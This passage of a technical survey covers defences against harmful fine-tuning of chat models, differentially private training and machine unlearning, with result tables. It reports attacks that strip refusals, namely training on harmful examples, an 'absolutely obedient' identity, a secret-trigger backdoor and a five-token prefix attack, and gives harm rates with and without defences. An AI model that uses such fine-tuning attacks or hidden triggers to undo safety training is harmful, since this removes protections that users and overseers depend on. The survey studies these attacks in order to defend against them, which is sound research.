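The gradient for each token is the ordinary one multiplied by 2σ(βₜdₜ). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more likely than it was under the reference model. The strength βₜ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If training has raised a token's probability from 1% to 10%, its gradient is 2% of the ordinary size at positions two to five, but 89% later in the answer. The method needs the reference model but no safety data. Although Qi and colleagues call it constrained fine-tuning, it slows change but sets no fixed limit on it.

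| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary | Llama-2-7B-Chat, limited | Gemma-1.1-7B, ordinary | Gemma-1.1-7B, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of an "absolutely obedient" identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers after a secret trigger (tested with it) | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
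| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The table shows harmful scores. The limit barely affected the summaries. On maths, it reduced Llama's improvement by about a quarter but did not reduce Gemma's. Llama's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 37.4% with the limit, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training.

The limit barely constrains later tokens, so it would do little to stop the model from learning from a training example that opens with a refusal and then gives harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues also trained the model to refuse after the first part of a harmful answer. This cut the success rate of the five-token attack from 42% to 3%, but the model remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

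Later work suggests that refusals need not be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers. The model's activations at that marker clearly indicated that the content was harmful, and the signal grew clearer as the answer got longer. The model apparently still represents the content as harmful after it has stopped refusing, which supports the account in *When Safety Routing Breaks*.

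### Training only the low-conflict attention heads

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, want to add safety while preserving general ability. Their method, conflict-aware sparse tuning (CAST), chooses among attention heads, the units that let a model draw information from earlier tokens. Before training, it gives each head a score:

conflict = ½(1 − cos(g, h)) · exp(u − s)

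Here g and h are the gradients of the general and safety losses for that head. To get u and s, the researchers switch the head off, measure the changes in general accuracy and in refusals, and rank each change against those for other heads on a scale from 0 to 1. A head scores high if its gradients conflict and it matters more for general ability than for safety.

CAST then trains only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores. To test the choice, Cai and colleagues trained equal numbers of low-conflict, high-conflict and randomly chosen heads on the same data. The table gives average general ability / average safety, in per cent:

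| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Most of the benefit came from training fewer heads. On Llama, training a random quarter of the heads preserved 21 points more general ability than training all of them, and choosing the low-conflict quarter added only 3.5 points. The conflict score was better at identifying heads to avoid, at least on Qwen and Mistral, where training the high-conflict quarter did 12 to 16 points worse than training a random quarter.

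Scoring takes about a minute per head with 100 samples, or roughly 17 hours for the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. CAST also changes only the query matrices, which determine what each head looks for, and does not update the map during training.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

SafeLoRA and AsFT assume that the weight difference between the base and aligned models identifies directions specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They took the strongest directions in that difference and in the weight change from training the base model only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on maths or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in these directions.

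If the alignment directions were specific to safety, this should have removed most of the harm. With Llama-2-7B, harmful training raised the harm rating from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the part of the update in the strongest quarter of alignment directions gave 2.34, while keeping only the part in a random quarter gave 1.91. The alignment directions also preserved slightly more of the gain in maths than the random ones did. Any training seems to have a large effect in the alignment directions.

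Ponkshe and colleagues then trained on maths data with 20% harmful examples and removed the alignment directions from the update, which reduced both harm and maths accuracy. Harmful updates also shared more of their main directions with maths updates than with alignment updates. A method that removes or keeps such directions would therefore lose useful learning along with the harm.

Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap in activations. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more directions with each other than with those from maths prompts. But this test can miss differences within a shared direction. If harmful prompts have values near +1 along one direction and harmless prompts have values near −1, both groups share that direction, yet a single cut-off separates them. *Any-Depth Alignment* found such a separation at inserted markers, whereas Ponkshe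 and colleagues measured activations at the last generated token.

The result may also depend on how developers train the model for safety. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA produced changes nearly at right angles to the model's main weight directions, with a similarity typically below 0.1. Training all the weights gave values generally above 0.4. This comparison doesn't show whether the LoRA changes also avoid the directions that later tasks need.

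SafeLoRA and AsFT can work even if safety has no subspace of its own. Labelling film reviews requires little change to a capable model, so a method can discard much of the update and still leave enough for the task. Maths requires more change, and in Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison both methods left Qwen-3.5-4B less accurate at maths than before fine-tuning. A useful control would be to shrink the whole update evenly until the model matches the method's harmful score. The main experiments for SafeLoRA and AsFT don't include this control.

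This objection matters less for the other methods. Qi and colleagues limit output probabilities, so their method needs no special direction in the weights. SaLoRA finds its directions from the model's responses to harmful prompts, which Ponkshe and colleagues didn't examine in their weight tests. CAST requires only that some heads be safer to train than others, and its comparison with random heads tests this requirement directly.

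### Restricting weights or correcting gradients

A developer who receives a finished adapter can't correct its training gradients, so SafeLoRA is the practical choice. Scaling the adapter down, which needs no base model, is a useful comparison. *CSULoRA* (2026) is a gentler option that weakens the less aligned parts of an update without removing them.

When the developer controls training, the choice depends on how much the model has to learn. AsFT suits narrow tasks such as classification, where limiting weight movement reduces accuracy only slightly. If the data may contain harmful examples and the task requires substantial learning, gradient correction is the better starting point. It adapts as conflicts appear, but it requires trusted safety prompts and roughly doubles training time. Without such prompts, the first-token limit is a reasonable alternative for models that refuse with a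 few standard phrases.

Training a random quarter of the heads is an easy first experiment for adding safety to a capable model. A developer can then combine CAST with PCGrad. On Llama, the combination scored 64.8% for general ability and 89.7% for safety, while PCGrad on all heads scored 59.7% and 89.8%. On Qwen, the combination raised safety from 77.0% to 80.4% with no loss of general ability. On Mistral, it gained six points of safety but lost two of general ability.

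## Training under a differential privacy guarantee

Differential privacy directly addresses the memorisation of details such as a patient's name by limiting how much any one training record can affect the trained model. A model can still memorise such details when fine-tuning is allowed to change only some of its weights.

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

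Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The probabilities come from randomness that the developer adds to training. The privacy budget ε sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for cases that break this limit, often 1 in 100,000 or less.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's report was in the training data. If we ignore δ, studying the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε:

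| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest justified confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 4 | 55 times | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, a common choice for language models, the formal guarantee allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether a record was in the training data. Real attacks usually achieve much less, though a private model can still leak. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) reports the chance that an attack ranks a random training record above a random unseen one, where guessing scores 50%. Private preference training at ε = 4 lowered this figure from 70% to 62% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 74% to 70% for Qwen-3-4B. The formal guarantee at ε = 4 allows up to 98%.

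The guarantee doesn't forbid any particular output, so a private model may state a patient's name if it would have been almost as likely to do so when trained without that patient's record. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that private fine-tuning also doesn't protect anything the starting model had already learned. For example, the models used by Szep and colleagues could complete some patients' names before any fine-tuning. Training under the guarantee also doesn't teach a model when sharing personal information is appropriate, which is a question of contextual privacy.

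The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a patient has five reports and each is a separate record, the effective ε for that patient can be five times as large. A secret that appears in hundreds of records has almost no formal protection.

Two properties make the guarantee practical. Further processing of the model can't weaken it unless that processing uses the private data again. If a developer does reuse the data, the privacy losses add up, so the developer can divide one privacy budget between several stages.

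### Clipping, noise and accounting

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it draws a random batch of B records and computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each one. It then shortens any gradient longer than a threshold C:

clip(gᵢ) = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

No record can now contribute a vector longer than C. The method adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the batch size:

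ḡ = (1/B) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise ]

The noise is a separate normal random number for each trained parameter, with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. The weights then move by −ηḡ as usual. Developers can instead pass ḡ to an optimiser such as AdamW without weakening the privacy guarantee.

Every step uses some of the privacy budget. A program called an accountant calculates the total used from σ, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch. Small random batches use less of the budget per step because any given record is usually absent. In practice, the developer chooses ε, δ and the length of training, and the accountant calculates the σ needed.

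DP-SGD meets the privacy requirement through its training procedure, so there is no second loss to trade against the first. It satisfies its limit on every run, even if the model learns nothing useful, whereas Safe RLHF has to measure harm and adjust a multiplier until the model satisfies the limit. DP-SGD's guarantee depends on correct code and correct privacy accounting, so nobody can confirm it by examining the finished model.

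### How privacy interferes with learning

There is no safety gradient here, so the interference comes from how DP-SGD changes the task gradient. Clipping biases the average gradient. Suppose four records have gradients of 5, −1, −1 and −1 for a single weight. Their average is 0.5. After clipping at 1, the gradients are 1, −1, −1 and −1, and the average is −0.5, so the weight moves the wrong way. Records with unusually large gradients lose the most influence, and a larger batch doesn't remove this bias.

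Noise causes a different problem. Its length after averaging is about σC√d / B, where d is the number of trained parameters. With C = 1, σ = 1 and a batch of 1,000:

| Trained parameters | Length of the noise | Greatest possible length of the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.2 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1.0 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 1 |

The gradient will usually be shorter than 1, because the gradients of different records point in different directions. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the damage that noise can do in one step. The bound grows with the squared length of the noise, so training ten times as many parameters makes it ten times as large.

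A batch of 10,000 would make the noise in the table ten times shorter. But larger batches need more computation, and unless training has fewer steps, each record takes part in more of them, so σ may have to rise. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained with ε = 2, used about 500,000 sequences per batch, according to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026).

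Training fewer parameters, often with LoRA, also reduces the norm of the noise. But it limits how the model can change, and the gradient for the trained parameters may be too weak for the model to learn the task.

### Choosing which layers to train

Sha and colleagues look for layers that can learn the task and tolerate noise. Testing layers on the private records would use up the privacy budget, so they first build a substitute dataset. A commercial model writes generic examples, such as film reviews, from a prompt with no private content. Each private record counts as one vote for the generated example most similar to it. The method adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the examples with the most votes and uses a second noisy vote to label them. By default, this stage uses ε = 0.3 of the privacy budget.

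The method then briefly trains different sets of layers on the substitute data. It adds the most damaging noise it can find at the strength expected in private training, and keeps the set of layers that still gives the best accuracy. Training on the private records uses the rest of the privacy budget and changes only those layers.

The experiments used 1,024 private records for each of four text-classification tasks. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

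| Parameters trained | RoBERTa-Large, ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | OPT-350M, ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.0 | 74.8 | 75.1 | 59.9 | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| LoRA | 71.3 | 74.9 | 76.0 | 56.2 | 58.4 | 60.0 |
| Selected layers | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| LoRA in selected layers | 71.4 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 56.4 | 59.5 | 61.4 |

Selecting layers improved results by one or two points in most cases, but a poor selection lowered accuracy by more than a good one raised it. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-Large scored 77.0% at ε = 1 with the layers the method selected and 76.3% when every layer was trained. It scored 67.1% when Sha and colleagues chose the layers using ordinary random noise instead of the most damaging noise. Training fewer than nine layers gave very low accuracy.

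In the OPT results, training few parameters with LoRA did worse than training all the weights at every privacy budget, by more than seven points at ε = 10. The results also show that the length of the noise is only a rough guide to how much it harms training. With 350 million parameters and a batch of 64, a noise multiplier of 1 would make the noise about 290 times as long as the averaged gradient could be. The model probably still learned because most random changes hardly affect its answers and partly cancel out over many steps, while the useful part of the gradient keeps pointing in a similar direction. The 300 steps of non-private fine-tuning in the set-up may also have helped, but such steps preserve the guarantee only if they use public or synthetic data.

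### Learning how much to clip

A single clipping threshold may suit some layers and not others, and the best threshold can change during training. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) trains a small controller alongside the language model to set a separate threshold for each LoRA adapter and one noise multiplier for all of them. The controller's reward is the improvement in the model's predictions per unit of ε used.

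The experiments fine-tuned four models on hospital records rewritten as template sentences, with ε from 0.5 to 8. They measured perplexity, which is 1 when a model assigns probability 1 to every correct token and rises as those probabilities fall. For GPT-2 at ε = 0.5, the controller lowered average perplexity from 2.14 to 1.49. For the Llama and Mistral models, it lowered perplexity by between 0.9% and 4.7%. On average, the controller matched the final result of the best competing method after 29% of the training steps.

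The methods may not have given equal privacy, for two reasons. First, the controller uses the lengths of individual records' gradients before any noise is added, and the algorithm's privacy accounting doesn't account for this. Second, the algorithm clips each adapter's gradient separately and scales the noise to that adapter's threshold, although one record can change every adapter at once. With n adapters, the effective noise multiplier is therefore σ/√n, where σ is the value used in the accounting. Mistral-7B has 64 adapters in this set-up, so its effective multiplier is σ/8. Attacks on the trained models found no more leakage than with other methods, but that result can't establish the stated ε.

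### Private preference training

Preference data can reveal what users asked and what annotators believe, but protecting all of it makes the trained model less accurate and training slower. Jiang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to DPO with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a batch of 64 and ε = 16. The trained model ranked the preferred answer higher in 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO and 50% for guessing. Private training also took six times as long, because DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each example.

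When the prompts and answers are already public, only the annotator's choice needs protection. Jiang and colleagues use a property of the DPO loss to protect it with much less noise. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the gradient is −βψv, where v is the gradient of log π(a) − log π(b). The number ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. If the annotator had chosen b, the gradient would be −β(ψ − 1)v. Reversing the choice therefore changes only the number multiplying −βv, by exactly 1.

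Their method, PrivDPO, adds randomness only to that number. At ε = 1, it replaces ψ with ψ + 0.58 73% of the time and with ψ − 1.58 the other 27%. The opposite choice would give the same two values with the percentages swapped, so seeing the result can change the odds between the two choices by at most a factor of e. The noise averages to zero, so it adds no bias, and its size doesn't depend on the number of trained parameters.

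At ε = 1, the Qwen model trained with PrivDPO ranked 63.6% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64.8% with ordinary DPO. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 64.9% and 66.2%. The method also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model and added almost no training time. Each further pass through the data adds another ε to the total, so the experiments used only one pass. PrivDPO does not protect private information in a user's prompt.

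Gao and Yang protect prompts, answers and choices together by replacing the private dataset with a synthetic one. For each private comparison, they take the difference between numerical summaries of the two answers and reduce it to 20 numbers. They sort the comparisons into five groups and train a reward model on each group with DP-SGD. Each reward model has only 20 parameters, so the noise stays small. A language model then writes five answers to each of many public prompts, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a new training pair.

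The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the one people preferred in the original data. Both private methods use ε = 4.

| Model trained | Before training | DPO, no privacy | Private DPO | Synthetic pairs written by Qwen-3-4B | Synthetic pairs written by Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.2 | 59.1 | 45.8 | 60.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 48.2 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 86.5 | 51.7 |
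| Gemma-2-2B | 7.3 | 33.9 | 30.1 | 36.2 | 36.0 |

Direct private DPO kept between 60% and 86% of the improvement from ordinary DPO. Privacy noise hurt the synthetic-data method less, lowering its results by only 0.4 to 1.8 points. But its results depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. When Llama wrote them, the method did worse than direct private DPO on two of the three models. Gao and Yang report that their synthetic-data method still did better in separate tests where both methods used the same prompts or the same answer-writing model.

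Training on the synthetic data also reduced the membership attack to roughly chance, at about 51%. The attack stayed near chance when Gao and Yang removed the privacy noise, so most of the resistance to it came from not training on the original records. A developer who skipped the noise would pass the same test without a formal guarantee.

*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a private version of AdamW beats DP-SGD for both DPO and reinforcement learning. With DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at ε = 3, the reward score was 1.88 with private AdamW and 1.69 with DP-SGD. However, the algorithm clips the gradient of a whole batch instead of each record's gradient, and the paper describes its privacy accounting in two incompatible ways. The stated values of ε are therefore unreliable, though the comparison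 of optimisers may still be useful.

### Private models make more false statements

Ramesh and colleagues asked whether private training makes models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training data end in 2020, on Wikipedia articles written later. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science, mixed with 20,000 others. They then gave the model each title, had it write an article, split the text into individual claims and used a second model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of claims that the checker found supported:

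| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The drops are small, about 2.5 points for science and four to six for AI, but they erase most of the gain from fine-tuning. On AI articles, the model trained with ε = 8 did slightly worse than the model before fine-tuning. When Ramesh and colleagues averaged the results by topic, the drop on AI articles at ε = 16 was not statistically significant.

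Human readers found a larger gap when they checked AI articles on which the private and non-private models had similar automatic scores. In the better articles, they found 54% of the non-private model's claims supported, compared with 32% of the private model's at ε = 16. Private training did not erase facts the models had already learned, since scores on older Wikipedia articles barely changed.

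When the private models had failed to learn a fact, they often invented details rather than writing something vague or stopping early. For example, given the title "AlphaEvolve", the name of an AI coding system from Google DeepMind, both private models described a video game.

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the increase in false statements to noise flattening the model's predictions. Private models spread their probability over more possible next tokens, especially at smaller ε. Raising the sampling temperature similarly makes a model choose less likely tokens more often, but private training on new facts also changed which tokens ranked highest, which temperature does not do. Adding noise to the counts in a simple word-pair model also produced more false statements.

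They also tested how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts even at that frequency.

Differential privacy is meant to stop a model from learning a fact found in only one record, but it allows the model to learn a fact found in 60. A guarantee of ε = 13 for one record can weaken to as much as ε = 780 for 60 records together, which is practically no limit. The failure to learn common facts therefore comes from DP-SGD rather than from the guarantee, and a better private method could in principle avoid it.

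Part of the measured effect on GPT-J may come from other differences in training. The private runs used batches of 4,096 and the ordinary run used batches of eight, so the ordinary run made roughly 380 times as many weight updates. A run with large batches and no noise would help separate the effect of these differences from that of the noise. Developers who train privately still face both effects, because private training needs large batches.

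The gap is larger for VaultGemma, which was pretrained privately. On the science articles, 39.5% of its claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predates the articles. VaultGemma and Gemma 3 had different training data, so privacy may not account for the whole difference.

Lower perplexity doesn't mean fewer unsupported claims. At ε = 16, the private GPT-J model often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one on science topics but made more unsupported claims. A hospital therefore can't use the perplexity gains that Khadangi and colleagues report to judge whether the model's summaries are accurate.

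### Whether private fine-tuning preserves refusals

The studies above measure accuracy, perplexity, preferences and factual support, but they don't compare refusal rates before and after private fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues come closest, because one of their datasets covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. With ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 preferred their Qwen model's answers to those of the ordinary DPO model 48.7% of the time, close to a tie. But GPT-4.1 judged both qualities together, so a model could do well on this test and still answer more harmful requests.

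Evidence from non-private training is mixed. Springer and colleagues' theory implies that random noise should rarely affect refusals, but noise removed Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

A small ε limits what one harmful record can do, but the limit is 100 times weaker for 100 harmful records, which was enough to undo refusals in several of the earlier experiments. A small ε also gives little protection against thousands of harmless records that all push the model towards answering. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model privately should therefore test its refusals before and after training, just as with ordinary fine-tuning.

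## Removing specific data while keeping the rest

Differential privacy has to be in place before training starts. If a developer has already trained a model without it and must now remove a patient's records or a copyrighted novel, the surest remedy is to train a new model on the remaining data. Retraining for every request would cost far too much, so developers look for a short round of extra training that gives nearly the same result. Researchers call this machine unlearning. It requires a forget set, which contains the data to remove, and a retain set, which contains data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

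### Why raising the loss damages the model

The obvious method is gradient ascent, which fine-tunes the model to increase the loss −log π(y | x) on the forget set. The gradient with respect to the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. Ordinary training therefore slows down as it succeeds, since the gradient is only 0.01 at p = 0.99. Gradient ascent lowers p, so its gradient grows, reaching 0.99 at p = 0.01 and staying close to 1 however small p becomes. The loss has no maximum, so training doesn't stop on its own, and it keeps changing weights that also support the model's other abilities.

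*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) tests data removal on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. After Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had learned all the authors, the paper used gradient ascent to remove some of them. Removing 10% of the authors cut the model's general utility score to 0.000, and removing 5% cut it to 0.008. Removing 1% left utility at 0.60, but the model still assigned an average probability of 0.48 to the answers it was meant to forget, compared with 0.17 for a model retrained without those authors.

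Two common methods soften this. GradDiff adds the retain loss with a fixed weight. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget answers like the rejected answers in DPO, so its gradient shrinks once those answers are much less likely than they were under the original model. Both methods still minimise a weighted sum, with no explicit limit on the forget loss or the retain loss.

### Forgetting within a limit on the damage

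Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, put the limit on the retain side. Their method, primal-dual unlearning (PDU), minimises a forgetting loss subject to

R(θ) ≤ (1 + a) · R(θ₀)

where R is the average loss on the retain set, θ₀ is the original model and a is the fractional increase that the developer allows.

The forgetting loss acts on the scores that the model gives every possible token before it converts them to probabilities. For each token of a forget answer, it is

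(highest score − mean score)²

If four tokens have scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the highest score is 3 and the mean is 1, so the loss is (3 − 1)² = 4. The loss reaches zero only when all the scores are equal, so unlike gradient ascent it has a definite end point. Maximising entropy has the same end point, but its gradient near that point is inversely proportional to the vocabulary size, which can exceed 100,000 tokens.

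Training begins with a few warm-start passes that keep the multiplier λ fixed, so the objective is an ordinary weighted sum. After that, λ adapts at every step in the usual way. While the retain loss is within its limit, λ falls and training concentrates on forgetting.

These results are for forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors. Each is written as utility / forgetting success, and higher is better for both. RMU, one of the baselines, pushes the model's internal activations on the text to be forgotten towards a random direction.

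| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.66 / 0.08 | 0.63 / 0.01 | 0.64 / 0.03 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| GradDiff | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.74 |
| RMU | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.90 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| PDU | 0.68 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.96 | 0.60 / 0.93 |

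The baselines all used a trade-off weight of 1, so tuning it might narrow the gap. PDU also suppresses correct answers about the removed authors much more than retraining without their data does. A model that never saw these authors still makes fluent guesses about them, and some are right. PDU flattens the scores the model would need to make such guesses. A judge model rated the fluency of the 3B model's answers 7.8 out of 10 after PDU, compared with 9.7 after retraining.

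PDU did less well on MUSE-News, where a model has to forget a set of BBC articles and remember others. With Llama 2 7B, PDU removed more of the targeted material than the other four unlearning methods tested, but its score on the retained articles fell from 0.56 to 0.40, the lowest of the five. With the 13B model, plain GradDiff was slightly better on both measures. A limit on average next-token loss evidently doesn't ensure that the model can still answer questions about the text.

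PDU also performed much worse after repeated requests or with a larger forget set. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combined forgetting and retention on MUSE-News into one score. PDU had the highest score after one request, 0.58, but it scored 0.02 after a second request and 0.005 with a forget set four times as large. Their own method, BLADE, stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 throughout. BLADE also limits the retain loss, but it takes three repair steps on retain data before each forgetting step, and it lowers λ at only a tenth of the rate at which it raises it. It also stops applying the forgetting loss to a token once that token's entropy reaches 70% of the maximum. When they used PDU's forgetting loss in BLADE, the model collapsed on another MUSE task, so PDU's failures may be due more to its forgetting loss than to its constraint.

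### Putting forgetting first

Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, argue that failing to remove sensitive data is unacceptable, so retention should get only what forgetting leaves over. In their formulation, the developer finds all the models that minimise the forget loss and picks the one with the lowest retain loss. Let f be the gradient of the forget loss and r the gradient of the retain loss. BLUR moves the weights against

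u = γf + r − (f · r / ‖f‖²) · f

The last term removes the component of r along f, whether that component opposes forgetting or helps it. Progress on forgetting is then γ‖f‖² for any retain gradient.

Suppose f = (2, 0) and r = (−3, 1). Their sum is (−1, 1), which has an inner product of −2 with f, so an ordinary step would make the model remember more of the data it should forget. With γ = 1, BLUR uses (2, 1) instead. This has an inner product of 4 with f and −5 with r, so the model forgets that data but gets worse on the retained data.

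The gradients for forgetting and retention often conflict. Reisizadeh and colleagues tracked the cosine between them while training Llama-2-7B on MUSE-News with NPO, and it was negative for most of the run. The pattern held at other trade-off weights and with GradDiff. The direction of the gradients' weighted sum also kept switching between favouring forgetting and retention.

Their toy example, meant to show that a weighted sum solves a different problem, is less convincing. The task is to find the number closest to 2 among those that minimise the forget loss |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, which is 1. A weighted sum also gives exactly 1 whenever the weight on the forget loss is at least 1.

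On MUSE-News, BLUR with the NPO loss kept more knowledge than the other methods while forgetting at least as much as all but gradient ascent, which destroyed the model. The scores are percentages:

| Method | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 31.3 | 22.9 |
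| NPO | 43.9 | 37.5 |
| NGDiff, which rescales the two gradients | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| BLUR | 29.0 | 46.7 |

They also tested BLUR on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security, using the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. With RMU's losses, BLUR cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. RMU alone cut it to 31.2%. Both methods left accuracy on MMLU at about 57%, compared with 58.1% before unlearning.

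Other teams have not matched the MUSE-News result. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran BLUR on the same model with the same learning rate, knowledge of the retained articles was 27.4%. Reisizadeh and colleagues reported their best checkpoint, which may explain some of the difference.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also reject BLUR's order of priorities. They argue that forgetting is destructive, so training should repair retained knowledge before each forgetting step. When they reversed this order in BLADE, its combined score on the Harry Potter books in MUSE fell from 0.82 to 0.51. But the reversed version kept nearly all the knowledge it was meant to retain and failed because it forgot too little, which is the opposite of the damage they predicted. It also lacked BLUR's projection, so the test is weak evidence about BLUR.

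### Setting a target for forgetting

PDU and BLUR both keep pushing the model to forget for as long as their losses allow. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, put the constraint on the forget side instead:

minimise R(θ) subject to F(θ) ≥ α

where F is the average loss on the forget set. Once F stays above α, the multiplier falls to zero, and SAUL then skips the forgetting step and trains only on the retain set. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for image generators, which must stay close to the original model while keeping a set distance from the unwanted images.

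A model can meet the target at its current weights and still recall the data after a tiny change to them. SAUL therefore measures F at the nearby weights where the forget loss is lowest, which it estimates with one gradient step. If F is 11 at the current weights but 8 a short distance away, a plain target of 10 is already met, but SAUL continues to raise F. For the retain loss, it uses nearby weights where the loss is higher, much like ASAM.

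Choi and colleagues tested this by removing information about 1% of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The first column of scores combines accuracy on real authors, world facts and the remaining invented authors. A GPT model judged all the answers.

| Method | Knowledge kept | Forgotten questions still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.9 | 82.5% |
| SAUL | 72.8 | Almost none |
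| SAUL without forget-side sharpness | 66.0 | Almost none |
| SAUL without the constraint | 57.3 | Almost none |
| SAUL without either | 61.2 | Almost none |
| PDU | 66.2 | 8.3% |
| BLUR | 71.4 | 36.0% |

Using sharpness without the constraint made the model worse, presumably because it strengthens a push to forget that never stops. The constraint helped most with real authors, a subject close to the forgotten one, raising accuracy from 41% to 71%.

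SAUL doesn't lead on every test. With 10% of the authors to forget, it kept 76.9, about the same as PDU at 77.1. Sharp Min–Max, another sharpness-based method, kept 79.7, or 82.0 when Choi and colleagues added SAUL's constraint to it. On WMDP, SAUL and BLUR tied, both with 54% on MMLU. SAUL took 63% longer than a method without the constraint or the sharpness steps.

The method's stated principle is to "forget enough, but no more than necessary", but its thresholds require much more forgetting than that. On TOFU, the threshold α was a loss of 10. If the loss is averaged per token, each correct token typically has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 at that threshold. The retrained model's probability of 0.17 corresponds to a loss of about 1.8. Choi and colleagues chose α by searching for values that left almost no overlap between the model's answers and the true ones.

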